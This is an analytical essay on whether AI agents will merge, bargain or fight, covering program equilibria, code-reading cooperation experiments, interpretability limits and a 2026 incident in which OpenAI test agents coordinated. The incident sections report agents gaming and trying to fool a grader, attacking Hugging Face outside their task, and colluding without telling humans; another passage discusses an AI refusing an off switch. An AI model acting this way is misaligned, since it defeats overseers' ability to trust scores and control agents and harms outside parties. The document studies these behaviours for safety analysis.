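States have also occasionally merged. England and Scotland had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments. Many Scots had lost money in the Darien scheme, a failed colony in Panama. Union would give them some compensation and access to England's colonies, according to History Revealed's *What were the Acts of Union?* England wanted Scotland to accept the German house of Hanover as the next royal family. The Scottish Parliament approved the treaty in January 1707 by 110 votes to 67, according to Scottish Archives for Schools' *The Union Achieved*.

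The negotiators had to settle something like a weight for each side. Scotland received 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, or about 8%, although it had roughly a sixth of the new state's people. It also received £398,085 10s, known as the Equivalent, for taking on a share of England's debt. The money was meant to compensate Darien investors, among others, but Royal Collection Trust's *Articles of Union between Scotland and England, 1706* describes it as a loan that Scotland would repay through duties on wine, beer and spirits. A further £20,000 helped the government get the treaty through the Scottish Parliament.

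The politicians who accepted these terms were not representative of the people who would live under them. People rioted in Scotland while its parliament debated the treaty. History of Parliament's *England, Scotland and the Treaty of Union, 1706-08* (2026) explains that the union's supporters avoided an early election because Scottish voters might have elected a majority opposed to the union. Instead, the existing parliament in Edinburgh chose the first Scottish MPs from among its own members.

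The two sides also kept separate interests after merging, and Scottish MPs often accused ministers of failing to honour the treaty. In 1712 Parliament restored the right of landowners to choose parish ministers in the Church of Scotland, which many Scots thought the union had ruled out. In 1713 it extended the malt tax to Scotland. The Earl of Seafield, who had signed the union as Scotland's chancellor, then proposed in the House of Lords that Parliament dissolve it, and lost by only four votes. Scotland could not appeal to an outside authority, because its own parliament no longer existed and the new one could change the terms.

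Dai's successor would avoid this last problem if it worked as intended. It would have a single goal, so it would contain no majority that could gain by overriding a minority. It would also have a reason to keep that goal, since changing it would make the current goal harder to achieve. People cannot merge this way now, although Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, suggest that connecting brains might one day let two people assure each other that they are fully committed to a common aim.

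AIs would still have to bargain over weights, and they would avoid the problem of unrepresentative negotiators only if they acted for themselves. An agent that merged on its owner's behalf would be in the position of the Scottish politicians, and its owner, like the Scottish public, might have to live with a deal someone else made.

Political unions are rare. *Uniting States* (Parent, 2011) describes them as a last resort for states that need to balance against a threat. *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* (Schwartz, 2019) replies that Parent left out valid cases, including the 1958 union of Egypt and Syria, which Syria left after three years, and that leaders may also unite states because of threats at home or for personal gain. On either view, the rarity of unions is weak evidence about whether AIs will merge, since states may avoid uniting mainly because of drawbacks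 that a merged AI would not have.

Companies merge far more often than states, partly because they have simpler goals. Shareholders on both sides mostly want money, and a merged company can give each of them a fixed fraction of its shares. But one side can still deceive the other. Daimler and Chrysler announced a "merger of equals" in 1998, and two years later Daimler's chief executive said he had always intended Chrysler to be a division. Daimler sold most of Chrysler in 2007. Two AIs that could inspect their successor before handing over their assets would be harder to mislead this way.

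AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, may find it easier to merge than AIs with complicated goals. Dai considers this bad news for humans. People's values are complicated and hard to write down, so an AI that served them faithfully might find it harder to merge with others.

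## Reading one another's code, and the causes of war

AIs that do not merge may, like states, fight over resources. Some critics of the comparison with humans think these AIs would still avoid most wars, because each could read the other's code and see whether it would keep a promise. Whether the critics are right depends on why states fight when a deal would leave both sides better off.

### Why states fight over what they could divide

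In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treated war as a puzzle because it destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose A and B both want a territory worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70. A range like this exists whenever fighting causes losses and the two sides agree on the odds. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why they could not agree on a split within the range, not just that they wanted the same land.

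One of the three explanations Fearon considers is private information. Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.9. War is now worth 80 to A, but B still believes the chance is 0.6 and will concede at most 70. If A reveals the weapon, B may find a defence against it. If A only claims to be strong, B has little reason to believe it, because a weak A would make the same claim.

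The two sides may also agree on the odds and still be unable to trust a deal, which is called a commitment problem. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for three years, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and A's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.6 to 0.1 after the first year. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170. B would rather promise A a total of 180 than fight now, because the deal would leave B with 120 and war would leave it with only 110. But A can receive at most 100 in the first year. After that, B could win the remaining 200 with probability 0.9, so it would concede no more than 30, whatever it had promised. A therefore attacks, because it can count on at most 130 from peace.

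Finally, a prize such as a throne or a holy city may be impossible to divide. If one side must get everything, no outcome gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon thought this rarely explains a war, because the side that gets the prize can usually compensate the other. The two sides could also draw lots, with a 60% chance for A, and avoid the losses of a war. But the loser would have to accept the result, which again requires a commitment.

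### Which causes readable code could remove

An agent's code might show the lowest offer it would accept and whether it would carry out a threat, but not how many computers its owner has or whether the owner has a secret weapon. Agents might still be able to verify such facts better than states can. Agent A could admit a copy of agent B's inspector, let it examine the weapon and report only A's chance of winning, and then delete it, much as Shulman suggested for the inspectors of rival superorganisms.

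Readable code would help most with commitment. In the three-year example, B could run a program that pays A 180 in total. As long as A could read the program and B couldn't change it later, A would have no reason to attack. The same method would make a lottery binding, so it would also deal with prizes that can't be divided.

Even perfect transparency does not determine which split the two sides should choose. If A's program accepts nothing below 65 and B's accepts nothing below 45, they will fight even though each can read the other's demand.

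### Cooperating with an exact copy

The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the standard model of mutually readable programs in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma only once, and each submits a program to play for them. With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs divided by 1,000, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The players can therefore cooperate without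 a court or any future dealings.

The method is fragile. Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a single comment to one copy's code makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compared a population of such programs to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

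Program equilibria also need not be peaceful. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone. More generally, game theorists have shown that programs that read each other's code can sustain almost any outcome, whether a good deal or a very unequal one, as long as each side gets at least what it could secure by itself.

### Cooperation by proof

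A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If FairBot's rules of proof are sound, no opponent can exploit it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose a system of proof can establish that if some statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself.

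The FairBots' code meets this condition for the statement "both programs cooperate", because if that statement has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate. The rest of the argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The system can then prove S, and can also prove that S has a proof.
3. Together these imply that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot can therefore prove that the other will cooperate, and does so itself.
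4. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what S states, so these steps are a proof of S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The argument depends on what the programs do rather than how they are written, so it also works for FairBots in different programming languages. A FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

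FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, though it would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault. Their preferred program, PrudentBot, also requires, before it cooperates, a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and itself, but exploits any program that cooperates unconditionally.

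Human owners have no source code to show, so they could not prove to a FairBot or a PrudentBot that they would cooperate, and either would defect against them. Agents that kept peace through such proofs would have a clear line between parties that can supply them and parties that cannot. That kind of line makes it safe to rob one group without alarming the rest.

### When the more generous program does worse

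*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length. DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CUPOD seems kinder because it cooperates by default and never exploits its opponent.

With a long enough search, however, two CUPODs defect against each other, while two DUPOCs cooperate. Löb's theorem explains both results. If there is a proof that two CUPODs will defect, each finds it and defects. Given that fact, the theorem guarantees that the proof exists. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do. After around five minutes of discussion, about 95% expected defection.

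The limit on proof length also matters. A CUPOD that can search only proofs of up to ten characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof that the program defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds a proof and defects. More intelligence can therefore turn cooperation into defection, even though neither program's rule has changed.

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions may work similarly. Two organisations that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well could fall out when they become transparent. They advise organisations to adopt a rule like DUPOC's first. They don't know what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, but they conjecture that DUPOC exploits it. If researchers can't determine how two programs a few lines long would interact, the designers of real agents could easily misjudge the effects of transparency.

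Programs can cooperate without strict proof that their opponents will. In one variant, each program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with at least some probability *q*, and then cooperates with probability *q* itself. Two such programs both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, which is 90% if *q* is 0.95. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed making simulation work by adding a little randomness. His program might cooperate immediately with a 5% chance and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, always in cooperation, but a program that always defects can exploit his program 5% of the time.

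### Language models that see one another's strategies

People who tried to write code-reading programs by hand had little success. Programs in a 2013 tournament received one another's source code, but the top three ignored it and played randomly, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026). Language models can understand code without formally proving what it does, and researchers have begun to test whether this is enough.

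Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

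Newer models are probably more accurate, but even small error rates matter when two agents must both read each other correctly. If each had an independent 12% chance of misreading the other, both would be right only about 77% of the time.

In a second experiment, copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour. Each pair played ten stages, and before each new stage the agents could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

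The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Every type generally did best against the agents told not to deceive, so honesty was something of a disadvantage. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful types became more common. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were each stable.

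These results don't isolate the effect of visible code, because the agents could also see how earlier rounds had gone. Their programs read the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move and doesn't require reading their code.

Glass replaced programs with short documents in plain English, each describing a player's strategy. One player sees the other's strategy, then either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all. A language model reads both documents and works out what the first player's strategy requires. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 pairings of nine strategies. Mirror, which shares only with strategies that would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that never shares came last with 40.4.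 GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus's verdict in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 agreed in 78.

The payoffs favour sharing. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so when the money is split, the giver loses 0.68 points and the recipient gains 3.43. A strategy can therefore share with five others and still come out ahead if this leads just one more to share with it. The choice of strategies also matters, because seven of the nine were conditional. A strategy gains nothing by sharing if all the others always take.

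Glass also simulated what happens when successful strategies spread. With strong selection, unconditional givers died out in about 80% of the starting mixes, because one successful strategy punished them for sharing with takers. The other 20% led to a population that protected them. So visible strategies can support cooperation and still leave the most generous members badly off.

Two Mirrors face the same circular problem as two FairBots, and their rules would allow either sharing or taking. The judge chose sharing, a result Glass attributes to the judge rather than to either strategy. Two real agents would have no such judge. The judge also carries out each strategy as written, so a player cannot publish one strategy and follow another.

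*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas when no mechanism is added to encourage cooperation. Of the four kinds of mechanism it tested, third-party mediators and contracts with payments worked best. Repeating the game helped much less when an agent's partners kept changing. Mediators and contracts are old human institutions, and neither requires agents to read one another's code.

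### Weights are hard to read

In the experiments with visible strategies, a short program or document determines how each agent plays. An ordinary AI agent instead decides by running its model, whose weights are billions of numbers. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to feed one network's weights into another, because the weights have no clear structure and different sets can produce the same behaviour. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, they therefore have agents express their strategies as source code.

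Even the companies that make the models can't fully read their weights. Anthropic's team described moving away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how its networks work in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 3 December 2026). It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

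Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and the company uses monitors based on such tools. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

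Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why one can't simply read a network like a program. A single neuron may contribute to several unrelated computations. The weights may also contain strong connections between parts that never act together, which suggest a function that doesn't exist. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, are more optimistic. They find that individual neurons are mostly inactive and that one can describe them concisely and predict when they will fire.

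A rival with a good description of every neuron in an agent would still not know what the agent will do when it could gain from betrayal and nobody could punish it. That situation may never have arisen before, and predicting the agent's behavior in it requires knowing how all the parts will work together.

Tennenholtz's program doesn't require such understanding, because two agents could check that their weights are identical without knowing what the weights do. But agents also follow instructions, so the check would have to cover those too, and it would fail because rival owners give their agents different instructions.

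Agents can avoid much of the problem by handing the decision to a short program that both can read and giving that program control of the money or computing time at stake. This may work well for trade, but it is a weaker safeguard against attack because the program can enforce a promise only with the resources it holds.

### Hidden programs and false ones

Owners often have good reasons not to let others read their agents. Suppose a buyer's agent has instructions to pay up to $900 for something the seller would sell for $600. A seller who can read the instructions will ask for $900. Openness can also help an attacker. *RevengeBench* (2026) includes a test in which a model repeatedly rewrites its program to beat a fixed opponent, sometimes with access to the opponent's real source code. A company that lets a rival inspect its weights also risks the theft of a very expensive model.

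A trusted inspector could read the code and report only whether the agent will keep a particular promise. But then the two sides depend on a third party, as people do when they use a notary or an arms inspector. They also need a way to know that the inspected program is the one that will run. An agent usually runs on computers its owner controls, so the owner can show the inspector a peaceful program and run an aggressive one.

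Special hardware can certify which program a computer has loaded, but it can't show what the owner's other computers are doing. An owner could let the certified agent honour a treaty while a different agent, or a human employee, prepares an attack. States can also prepare attacks in secret, but an army is harder to hide than a file.

The owner may also update the agent, and a promise in this month's code gives little assurance if next month's version leaves it out. Voters and legislatures can also change a state's government and policies, but usually more slowly than a company can replace a model.

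### Faster shifts in power

Simon Goldstein, who with Peter Salib proposed legal rights for AIs, also applies Fearon's theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, and argues that war with them would be unusually likely. He stresses three causes.

Humans and AIs might disagree about who would win a war. Test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, there has been no earlier war between them to learn from, and AIs may analyse evidence differently from people. Power might also shift suddenly as AIs improved. And they might lack focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect. Human enemies have sometimes spared cities or stopped at a coastline, but AIs may have no cities or territory for humans to spare in return.

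Goldstein writes about conflict between AIs and humanity, and his argument changes when both sides are AIs. Two agents with similar training may interpret evidence the same way and see the same points as obvious places to stop fighting. If so, they should find it easier to make peace with each other than with humans, but this would do little to protect humans if the agents' bargains left them out.

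Power shifts remain a problem between agents, and copying makes the problem worse. A state needs years to raise and train an army, but an owner who gains access to twice as many computers can run twice as many agents the same day. A rival who sees this coming has a reason to attack first.

The speed matters because a gradual change leaves room for a deal. In the three-year example, A expected 170 from attacking at once. If A's chance of winning were going to fall only from 0.6 to 0.5, B could give A 100 in the first year and up to 110 over the next two, and A would prefer peace. A deal is possible as long as A's chance stays at or above 0.3. Goldstein cites a similar, later argument by Fearon that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through continuous shifts in power but not through sudden ones.

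Some bargains would shift power between the parties. Goldstein's examples are bargains over whether an AI may improve itself and whether humans may switch it off. If an AI accepts an off switch, it becomes weaker in every later negotiation, so it may refuse even when it likes the rest of the deal. Two rival agents could face the same problem over a data centre, because whichever gets it can run more copies of itself and then demand more, as a country that gains high ground can use it in the next war.

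Readable code could solve this problem if the stronger side's promise still held after that side grew. If it grew by running more copies of the same program, every copy would contain the same promise. But if an owner gains power by replacing its agents with a better model, the program that contained the promise disappears just when the other side most needs that promise.

### History as the source of a theory

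Goldstein draws on human wars throughout, but not to estimate what share of AI rivalries will end in war. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing strength. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Such cases support the idea that a side that expects to become much weaker may attack first. The same reasoning applies to any parties, human or not, that have conflicting aims, can harm each other and can't commit to keeping an agreement.

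History therefore informs the forecast through a theory, and forecasters can change the theory's inputs to fit a new case: how well agents know one another's strength, whether their promises bind their successors, and how fast power can shift. Agents with readable programs that nobody can alter would have far fewer commitment problems than states, while agents with unreadable weights, whose owners can replace them at any time, could easily have more. People can also choose some of these inputs. Rival owners could agree, for example, to announce large purchases of computing power in advance or to carry old promises over into new models.

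Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that even between states, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Rivals often have private information and still settle, so explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This limit matters less for a society of agents that has thousands of small disputes a day, because a forecaster could estimate how many will end badly without being able to predict any one of them, but it is a serious drawback if a single dispute could be disastrous.

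## OpenAI's agents in 2026 and the effect of shared training

The agents in the experiments with readable strategies played games that researchers had designed. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents met by accident during a test at OpenAI and worked out their own ways to divide work and settle disputes. They are the best-documented society of AI agents so far, and nearly all of them ran the same model.

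In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt reconstructed the events from the agents' messages and written reasoning (the text a model produces before it acts). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

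### How the agents met

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had a program to break into and one permitted way to do it. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many of their tasks were impossible because the permitted way did not work. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

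On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave other agents messages in a service they all used to install software, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attackers ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

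The agents were trying to get passing scores, and within hours they had found a way to work out the correct answers without doing the tasks. OpenAI's automated grader checked only the answers, but the agents believed it would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to find out how the grader worked and how to fool it, which was the aim of most of their joint projects, including the attack.

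### Coordinators, vetoes and promises

The agent that posted the first message called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget for its run. PHASEONE10841 gave this successor its notes and let it take over the research. The successor became the main coordinator, and while it was active it sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

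The agents also made rules for things they shared. A file or tool could have an owner, and an agent could post a HOLD to stop others from touching something or a VETO to block a plan. In one team, agent B owned a file that the others needed. The file disappeared, and B did not answer messages. Agent D had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It recalled that another agent had waited before acting in a similar emergency, so it announced a countdown and asked for vetoes. None came, and D posted its copy. When B returned, it thanked D. D had used a single earlier case as a precedent, much as people do when they settle a dispute by custom.

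In another case, an agent that wanted to email a researcher for access to a private dataset first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person. The first agent obeyed, although both were probably taking part in the attack on Hugging Face at the time.

The rules sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead. Another found that somebody had changed its work despite a HOLD, and suspected recklessness or malice. Any agent could also post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began digitally signing important messages. At least 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

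The investigators were at first unsure whether all this had any effect. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said the holds and vetoes might have been play-acting. She changed her mind after the team traced whole projects from first proposal to result and found that agents mostly followed the rules.

### Sacrifice and its limits

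Some joint projects needed experiments that could ruin the task of the agent running them. For instance, an agent might submit its work early, ending its own run, so that others could learn how the grader reacted. The successor assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. Many agents also considered themselves "poisoned", meaning they had already seen the correct answer and expected the grader to fail them whatever they did next.

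One poisoned agent still had a very large budget when a recruiter approached it. It hesitated, then reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps already near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." A second agent promised to run an experiment but later asked for two more hours. A third told the second that it had nothing to lose and could save hundreds of others, and added, "please honor commit". The second agent weighed an instinct to keep its remaining budget against "continuity and fairness" and decided to run the experiment, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

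Agent 49903 had proposed one of these types of experiment, and several other agents had tried it. When its run was nearly over, 49903 prepared a more ambitious version, then backed out. It was more than 90% sure that the agents' existing method would work, so it estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases, while the risk to its own task was perhaps more than 20%. Cotra cited such decisions when she told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents' altruism was "not absolute". They would accept a loss if it helped the others a lot, but often not if it helped them only a little.

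Participation in the attack was much more uniform. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined, though some may have done so only briefly. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task or questioned whether it was ethical. One refused because it judged the activity malicious. No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that had considered doing so.

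The agents' reasoning suggests that they joined the attack mostly because it looked useful for their own scores, rather than out of loyalty. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It found that 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers or returning help. The experiments are therefore better evidence of loyalty than the attack is.

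All these findings come from an investigation by three people who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. Those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what caused its actions.

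The agents in the transcripts were also atypical. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never found the message board. Those that did were more likely to have impossible tasks and large budgets, so the evidence is about agents that had tried for a long time and failed.

### Why nobody informed

People who commit crimes in large groups have to worry about informers. In 1605 an anonymous letter exposed the Gunpowder Plot, even though it had only about a dozen main conspirators. The Sicilian mafioso Tommaso Buscetta broke the Mafia's code of silence in 1984, after rivals had killed several of his relatives, and his testimony helped convict hundreds of people. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, had expected informers among AI agents too, and had argued that a conspiracy would collapse as soon as one of them told a human. After reading the investigation, he wrote on the Dwarkesh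 Podcast website that even the Mafia would envy the agents' level of silence.

If 1,200 people each had an independent 1% chance of informing, the chance that none would inform would be about one in 170,000. Either each agent's chance of informing was far below 1%, or their decisions were not independent, or both.

Human informers often want to avoid prison, collect a reward or take revenge. Police exploit this by offering leniency to the first member of a gang who talks. Nobody made the agents such an offer, and they had no reason to expect punishment that informing would reduce. That left conscience as a motive, and it rarely had much effect even on agents that recognised a problem. One of the few that thought of reporting what it saw decided this was not its task. Another noted that there was no user to notify. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. Cotra pointed out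 that the agents had internet access by then and could have emailed someone.

*How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, an essay on the incident, compares this with how societies control people. Parents and schools teach children how to behave, and police and prisons deter those who did not learn. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that serve the same purpose as police and prisons in its products. The same model can behave very differently in another setting. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers use, it found that the agents' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

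The human record probably also exaggerates how often conspirators inform, because plots that nobody betrays are less likely to become known. The agents also differed somewhat from ordinary conspirators. They worked hard to deceive an automated grader but seldom reasoned about hiding from people. A gang member knows that the police are on the other side and can go over to them, but most of these agents seem to have barely thought of humans as a side.

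### Training, orders and favours

OpenAI trains its leading models to work together through an approved communication tool. When it reviewed its records after the attack, it found that some agents without the tool had improvised other channels during training. This sometimes helped them, so training reinforced the habit. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing on data that the other agent should not have had, became much more common. This is strong evidence that training helped make the agents try so hard to find one another. It also suggests that being copies of the same model is not enough to make agents work together well. In August 2026 Anthropic described tendencies in current models that can make groups of agents fail in unexpected ways, so not every group works together smoothly.

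Patel suggested that OpenAI might have rewarded agents for the success of a group. This could explain why an agent would give up its own score, which training to communicate does not. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of solving a task, and one of them can abandon its own attempt to raise the others' chances to 20%. Doing so lowers its expected reward from 0.1 to zero if it is rewarded only for its own success, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 if every agent receives the group's total. Repeated training with group rewards would favour sacrifice, much as Hamilton's rule predicts for clones. The agents in the July test had separate scores, so by this explanation they would have been following a habit from training that no longer raised their scores.

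Shared reward is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the research model from the investigators' account, and investigating how the behaviour arose in training was outside their remit. Cotra noted that developers can do the opposite and train AIs to compete against one another, as they often do with game-playing AIs.

The agents may also have done as they were told. OpenAI identified messages from peers as one of the causes, and Wijk and colleagues think agents may have taken assignments on the board as instructions. One agent wrote that it should "obey collective". If obedience was the main cause, sacrifices should depend on who asked and how insistently, whereas if agents had learned to maximise a group's reward, sacrifices should depend on how much the group would gain. The agent that went ahead after a reminder of its promise fits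 the obedience explanation, and 49903's calculation fits the group-reward explanation. The earliest experiments are hard to explain as obedience to orders, because agents near the end of their budgets began them after reading 49903's suggestion, before any coordinator had taken charge.

Much human cooperation consists of exchanging favours. Wijk and colleagues found little explicit trade on the board, though in one case two agents each agreed to run a maintenance program for the other. They did not notice agents trying to benefit from the common work without contributing. Reciprocity may explain much of the everyday sharing, since a useful message took little effort to write and the board was valuable to everyone, but it cannot explain why an agent would end its own run to help others, because it would not be there to receive anything in return.

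Many volunteers had little left to lose, and recruiters chose them for that reason. This explains fairly well which agents volunteered and why 49903, which still thought it could pass, did not. But having little to lose doesn't explain why the volunteers chose to help. An agent that expects to fail can also stop working or tell a human what is going on, and Patel found it troubling that these agents helped their peers instead.

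### When copies face the same choice

The remaining explanation depends on the agents being copies. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Two exact copies of an agent might play this game in separate rooms, with the same information but no way to communicate or read each other's code. If the same computation produces both decisions, the copies must make the same choice, so they get either 3 each or 1 each. A copy that understands this seems to have a good reason to cooperate.

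The copies do not have to be perfect. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. The expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3*p*

defect: *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperation is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

This is correlated choice, in which agents decide alike without agreeing to because the same process produces their decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether it gives an agent a reason to cooperate. Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should consider only what its choice will cause. It can't affect the other copy's choice, and it gets more by defecting whatever the other copy does, so they say it should defect. Evidential decision theorists hold that an agent should also consider what its choice indicates about the other copy's. They can point out that two copies get 3 each if they both cooperate, but only 1 each if they both follow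 the causal theorists and defect.

A forecaster mainly needs to know whether real agents reason like this. None of the motives the investigators tallied is such an argument. An earlier experiment suggests that knowing the other player is a copy does not reliably make models cooperate. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, both players received 10 points and chose how many to put in a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed returned only 0.8 points to the contributor but also gave 0.8 to the other player.

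Long and Teplica told models they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. In the first study, when both players had instructions to put the common good first, the four models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round if told they were playing themselves. When both had selfish instructions, they contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them every round, the effects mostly shrank, and some changed direction.

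An agent that linked its choice to its copy's should have become more cooperative in all of these conditions, but these models did not. The experiment has limits because the models are now old and the researchers lied to them in these two studies. GPT-4o, for example, was really playing Claude Sonnet 4. But if models respond so differently to a change in wording, we cannot assume that the OpenAI agents cooperated because they recognized that their choices were linked.

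Copies can also make the same decisions without thinking about it, because they run the same weights. Several details of the July incident suggest this. Two agents introduced personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second apparently didn't know about the first. PHASEONE10841 started the main message board about five hours after other agents had set up a less popular one that it didn't know about. Newcomers often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, and Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents shared so much background.

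Shared training can explain why nearly all the agents made the same choice, but not why they chose to help. Copies that always betray one another are just as correlated as copies that always help, so the explanation for helping has to be what the agents learned in training.

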